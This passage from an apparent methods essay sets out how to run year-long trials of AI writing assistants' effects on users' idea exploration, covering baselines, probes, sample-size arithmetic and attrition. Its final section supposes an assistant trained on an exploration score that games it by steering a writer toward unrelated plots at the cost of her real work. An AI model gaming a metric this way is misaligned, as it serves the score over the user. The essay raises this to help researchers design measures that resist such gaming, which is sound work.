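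### Recording a baseline

Researchers need a record of each person's earlier work to calculate the new-idea rate, so everyone should start keeping one before anyone gets the assistant. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a trial with 5,940 customer-service agents at Alibaba, in which nobody had the assistant for the first four weeks and only the treatment group had it for the next four. In *In-Browser Agents for Search Assistance* (2026), 18 people installed a browser extension a week before it began making suggestions. Starting early also means that if being observed changes what people do, at least some of that change will happen during the baseline.

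Three months would be a reasonable baseline for fiction, because a writer may spend a month on one story. Researchers should also collect several years of old drafts and notebooks from people who still have them. They should recruit people who have not yet used AI for stories, or record how long each person has used it, since even a long baseline can't show how an experienced user worked before using AI.

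### Following people's own projects

The trial should then run long enough for habits to settle. In Dillon and colleagues' trial, 55% of the workers with access used Copilot in the first week, but about 37% did in a typical week of the last two months. In ten months with the assistant, participants would make several decisions about what to write next, and researchers could see what they do after the early experimenting.

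People should make those decisions themselves. In the trial of sycophantic AI, participants chose topics from a list of 16, which is better than having an experimenter assign them but still prevents anyone from taking up a subject the researchers did not think of. Once a month, each writer could submit whatever she has worked on and answer a few questions:

- Which ideas did you consider, and which did you put work into?
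- Had you worked on any of them before?
- Where did each idea come from?
- Which ideas did you drop, and why?

Records of users' exploration need to cover work outside the chat, including paper notebooks and conversations with friends. If researchers collect only chat logs from one group and notebooks from the other, they won't be able to tell whether a difference between the groups comes from how people worked or from the kind of record collected.

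Researchers can observe some outcomes without asking people. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers sent AI feedback on randomly chosen scientific papers and checked whether the papers' authors used AI tools in their writing over the next year. Researchers could similarly follow what writers publish after the monthly questions end.

### Testing people without the assistant

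Both groups also need assistant-free probes, with one before the trial and others every month or two.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) is an example of a long-term evaluation from another field. At weeks 0, 2 and 4, people judged news stories alone, discussed them with a chatbot, and then judged new stories alone. The new stories helped distinguish a lasting skill from help with a particular story. The chatbot improved people's judgments of the stories they discussed, but people did not develop a lasting ability to spot false ones.

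In a probe, the story writer could list plots for an unfamiliar setting for ten minutes, then describe three stories she would like to write next. The list tests how many kinds of idea she can produce on request, and the descriptions show which subjects she chooses when nobody supplies one. Researchers should give different people the settings in different orders, so that an easy setting in June isn't mistaken for an improvement. They should also supervise the probes or record the screen, because people who are used to an assistant may be tempted to open it.

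Repeated questions can change how people behave. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026), which followed museum staff for several years, warns that annual interviews about AI may have led them to pay more attention to it. A monthly question about new ideas could likewise prompt a writer to look for some. Researchers could measure this effect by giving a random part of each group only the first and last probes.

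After the ten months, everyone should work without the assistant for another month, so that researchers can look for a carry-over effect in people's own projects. Alibaba gave its assistant to all agents the day after its trial ended, so nobody could make this comparison. Researchers should also follow more than one outcome, because one effect can last while another fades. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave some hospital patients a chatbot before their appointments. In the following months, those patients still had more diagnostic tests than other patients, but they no longer received fewer prescriptions.

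Researchers should contact participants again after they have gone back to working as they like. Zhao and colleagues did so after two weeks, and *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) reports a one-year follow-up of people from a five-week experiment. After a year, the results may reflect both the trial and differences in what people chose to use afterward.

### If researchers can't withhold the assistant

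A university or employer that can't deny anyone an assistant can still encourage a random group to use one. Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, studied about 300 econometrics students in Chile who all had access to a course assistant. Emails to a random third of them raised reported use by 11 percentage points.

*Design-based nested instrumental variable analysis* (2025) explains the logic of using random encouragement in this way. If the encouragement affects the outcome only through use of the assistant, researchers can estimate the effect on people who used it because they were encouraged. In a simple case, they divide the difference in outcomes between the groups by the increase in use. If encouraged writers pursue 0.1 more new ideas a month and encouragement raises use by 20 percentage points, the estimated effect of use is 0.1 ÷ 0.2, or 0.5 new ideas a month. An email that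 says "try something unlike your last story" would make this estimate unreliable, because it could change what people write even if they never open the assistant.

Researchers can also randomize advice about how to use an assistant. When Gallegos sent students tips on using their assistant as a tutor, exam scores rose by 0.21 standard deviations. Encouraging them to use it had made no clear difference. A study of exploration could advise half of an assistant's users to come up with their own idea before asking for help.

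A simpler option for companies is to switch memory or suggested next steps on for a random half of users, ideally after screening the versions with model-only tests. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial by OpenAI and MIT that tested all nine combinations of three chatbot versions and three kinds of conversation. The same design with memory and suggestions, each either on or off, would have four combinations, and every user would contribute to the estimates for both features.

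The versions must differ only in the feature under test. In Akbulut and colleagues' trial, people in the memory group were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice after the first session, before it had any memories to use. The researchers suspect this was because their chatbot had instructions to personalize, which the ordinary chatbot did not have.

Outside researchers can't change a company's product, but they can ask people to install a browser extension. Qiu and colleagues propose extensions that alter a chatbot's answers, which would allow randomized trials of the feedback loop they suspect. An extension could also hide suggested next steps. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) discusses similar extensions for social media and notes that the results cover only people willing to install one and only changes possible from outside the platform. Extensions also can't alter phone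 apps, but Zhao and colleagues were able to detect phone use by checking each person's list of recent ChatGPT conversations.

### How many people to recruit

Suppose researchers want to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in a score for exploration. With one score per person and two equal groups, they need:

people per group = 2 × (1.960 + 0.842)² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 393

The 1.960 limits the chance of finding a difference when there is none to 5%. The 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 0.2. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a difference of 0.1 would take four times as many people.

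A single score is a poor guide to someone's usual range, since the writer may happen to be finishing a draft that month. Averaging ten monthly scores removes some of this noise, but not the lasting differences between people. If any two scores from the same person have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the average, as a share of the variance of one score, is:

[1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3] ÷ 10 = 0.37

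The study then needs 393 × 0.37, or about 146 people per group. If the researchers expect 30% to drop out, they must recruit 146 ÷ 0.7, or about 209 per group.

The result is sensitive to the assumed correlation of 0.3. Spotify listeners' range scores had a correlation of 0.72 from one month to the next. If people's ideas are about that stable, ten scores contain much less new information than they would at 0.3. But stable scores also make the baseline more useful. If people's baseline scores have a correlation of 0.5 with their later averages, adjusting for them reduces the 146 to about 110.

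Detecting a change in trend usually takes more people than detecting a change in average. Suppose the assistant makes no difference in the first month, but its effect grows steadily to 0.2 standard deviations by the tenth. Researchers would have to estimate each person's slope from ten noisy scores, which is less certain than estimating an average. People would also change by different amounts without the assistant, and the last row of the table assumes a standard deviation of 0.5 in how much they change over the ten months.

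| What the study tries to detect | People per group who finish | People to recruit per group |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of 0.2, one score each | 393 | 562 |
| Difference of 0.2, ten scores with a correlation of 0.3 | 146 | 209 |
| Difference of 0.2, ten scores with a correlation of 0.7 | 287 | 410 |
| Difference growing from 0 to 0.2, with otherwise identical trends | 270 | 386 |
| Difference growing from 0 to 0.2, with varied trends | 368 | 526 |

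Encouragement designs need far larger samples. If emails raise use by only 11 percentage points, an effect of 0.2 among the people they persuade becomes a difference of 0.022 between the groups. Even with ten scores per person, the study would need about 12,000 people in each group before allowing for dropout. A company could email that many users, but a university would need stronger encouragement, such as free subscriptions and training.

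These calculations don't apply to collective diversity, because it describes a group rather than a person. Researchers can plan for that measure by simulating the whole study many times, using ideas collected in a pilot, and counting how often the simulated study detects a difference of the size they care about.

### What to report

A small set of measures, reported together, would be easier to interpret than a long list:

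- Individual breadth, as the effective number of ideas at equal sample sizes.
- New-idea rate.
- Collective diversity within each group.
- Quality, as rated by people who don't know who used the assistant or when.
- Endorsement, meaning whether people are glad of how their work has changed.

The combination of results matters more than any one result. If the writer's breadth falls while her work improves and she is glad of the change, she may have found a subject worth staying with. The assistant may have distracted her if her breadth rises, her stories get worse and she wishes she had finished more of them. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends that researchers specify in advance what would count as a harmful change. They should also name one main measure in advance, because testing five makes a striking result more likely to occur by chance.

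Measuring users' endorsement takes more than one question at the end of a session. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) describes a browser extension that asks people to reflect right after using an assistant and again when a related email shows what happened next. Only eight people tried it, but the method would suit writers, who may like a plot at first and regret it several drafts later.

However, people's opinions can't replace the comparison between groups. Jiang, Guo and colleagues found in *Beyond One-Way Influence* that people could not accurately judge how much a chatbot had influenced them. The writer can say whether she likes her new range of subjects, but she may be wrong about whether the assistant caused it.

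### What can go wrong over a year

Recruiting extra people makes up for the number who drop out, but not for the bias that results if they differ from those who stay. Suppose half the writers in each group pursue four ideas and half pursue eight, for an average of six. If half of the four-idea writers with an assistant drop out, that group's average rises to 6.7 even though nobody's behavior has changed. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, 26% of the people who gave up AI for one day did not complete the final survey, compared with 14% of those who gave it up for two weeks and could earn a much larger bonus. Equal pay might reduce such a gap. Researchers should also ask people who leave to complete a short final survey, and report how the result would change if the missing people had explored unusually narrowly or unusually broadly.

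Novelty can make an early result misleading in either direction, so researchers should report the effect for each month as well as the average. The assistant may also change during the study. Keeping one version for ten months makes the groups easier to compare, but the results may describe a product that nobody uses any more. If the company updates the assistant, both versions in a comparison should change on the same day, and researchers should record the date. Enrolling participants in different months would help separate the effect of an update from the effect of longer use.

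People can also pass ideas between the groups. If the story writer tells a friend in the comparison group about the forged-painting plot, the assistant has influenced both of them, and the difference between the groups may shrink. Chen and colleagues used a design that can detect this. They randomly divided doctors into two sets, then offered the chatbot to a random half of the patients in one set and to none in the other. Patients without the chatbot had similar outcomes in both sets, so there was no sign that doctors were treating them differently after seeing patients who had used it.

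The same method would work with writing groups. Researchers would offer the assistant to half the members of some groups and to nobody in the others, then compare the members who weren't offered it across the two kinds of groups. This requires more people because members of a group tend to resemble one another.

These methods require people to share unfinished and sometimes very personal work. The extension in *In-Browser Agents for Search Assistance* kept its records on people's computers until they chose to submit them. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, OpenAI removed identifying details before giving MIT the conversations. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) recommends dynamic consent, which lets people revise their permissions during a study. A writer could then withhold a story about her divorce without leaving the trial. Researchers would need to count withheld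 stories, because they may be the ones furthest from people's usual subjects.

### When the measure becomes a target

Mitchell and colleagues also propose using long-term measures of people's behavior as feedback when training models. This could make assistants better for people over time, but an assistant trained to raise an exploration score might offer irrelevant variety instead.

Suppose the story writer would have spent six sessions finishing the cannery story. An assistant that keeps proposing unrelated plots persuades her to spend three of those sessions on a haunted lighthouse, a stolen racehorse and a war on Mars, none of which she returns to. Her effective number of ideas rises from 1 to about 3.5, and her new-idea rate from 0 to 75%, but she finishes only half of the cannery story.

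Researchers can make an exploration measure harder to game by counting an idea as pursued only if the person returns to it on another day or puts a set amount of work into it. They could also detect some of the damage from gaming by measuring the quality of the ideas and whether users later endorse them. But a developer could train on those measures too, so outside researchers should keep some probes and scoring methods private until the trial ends.
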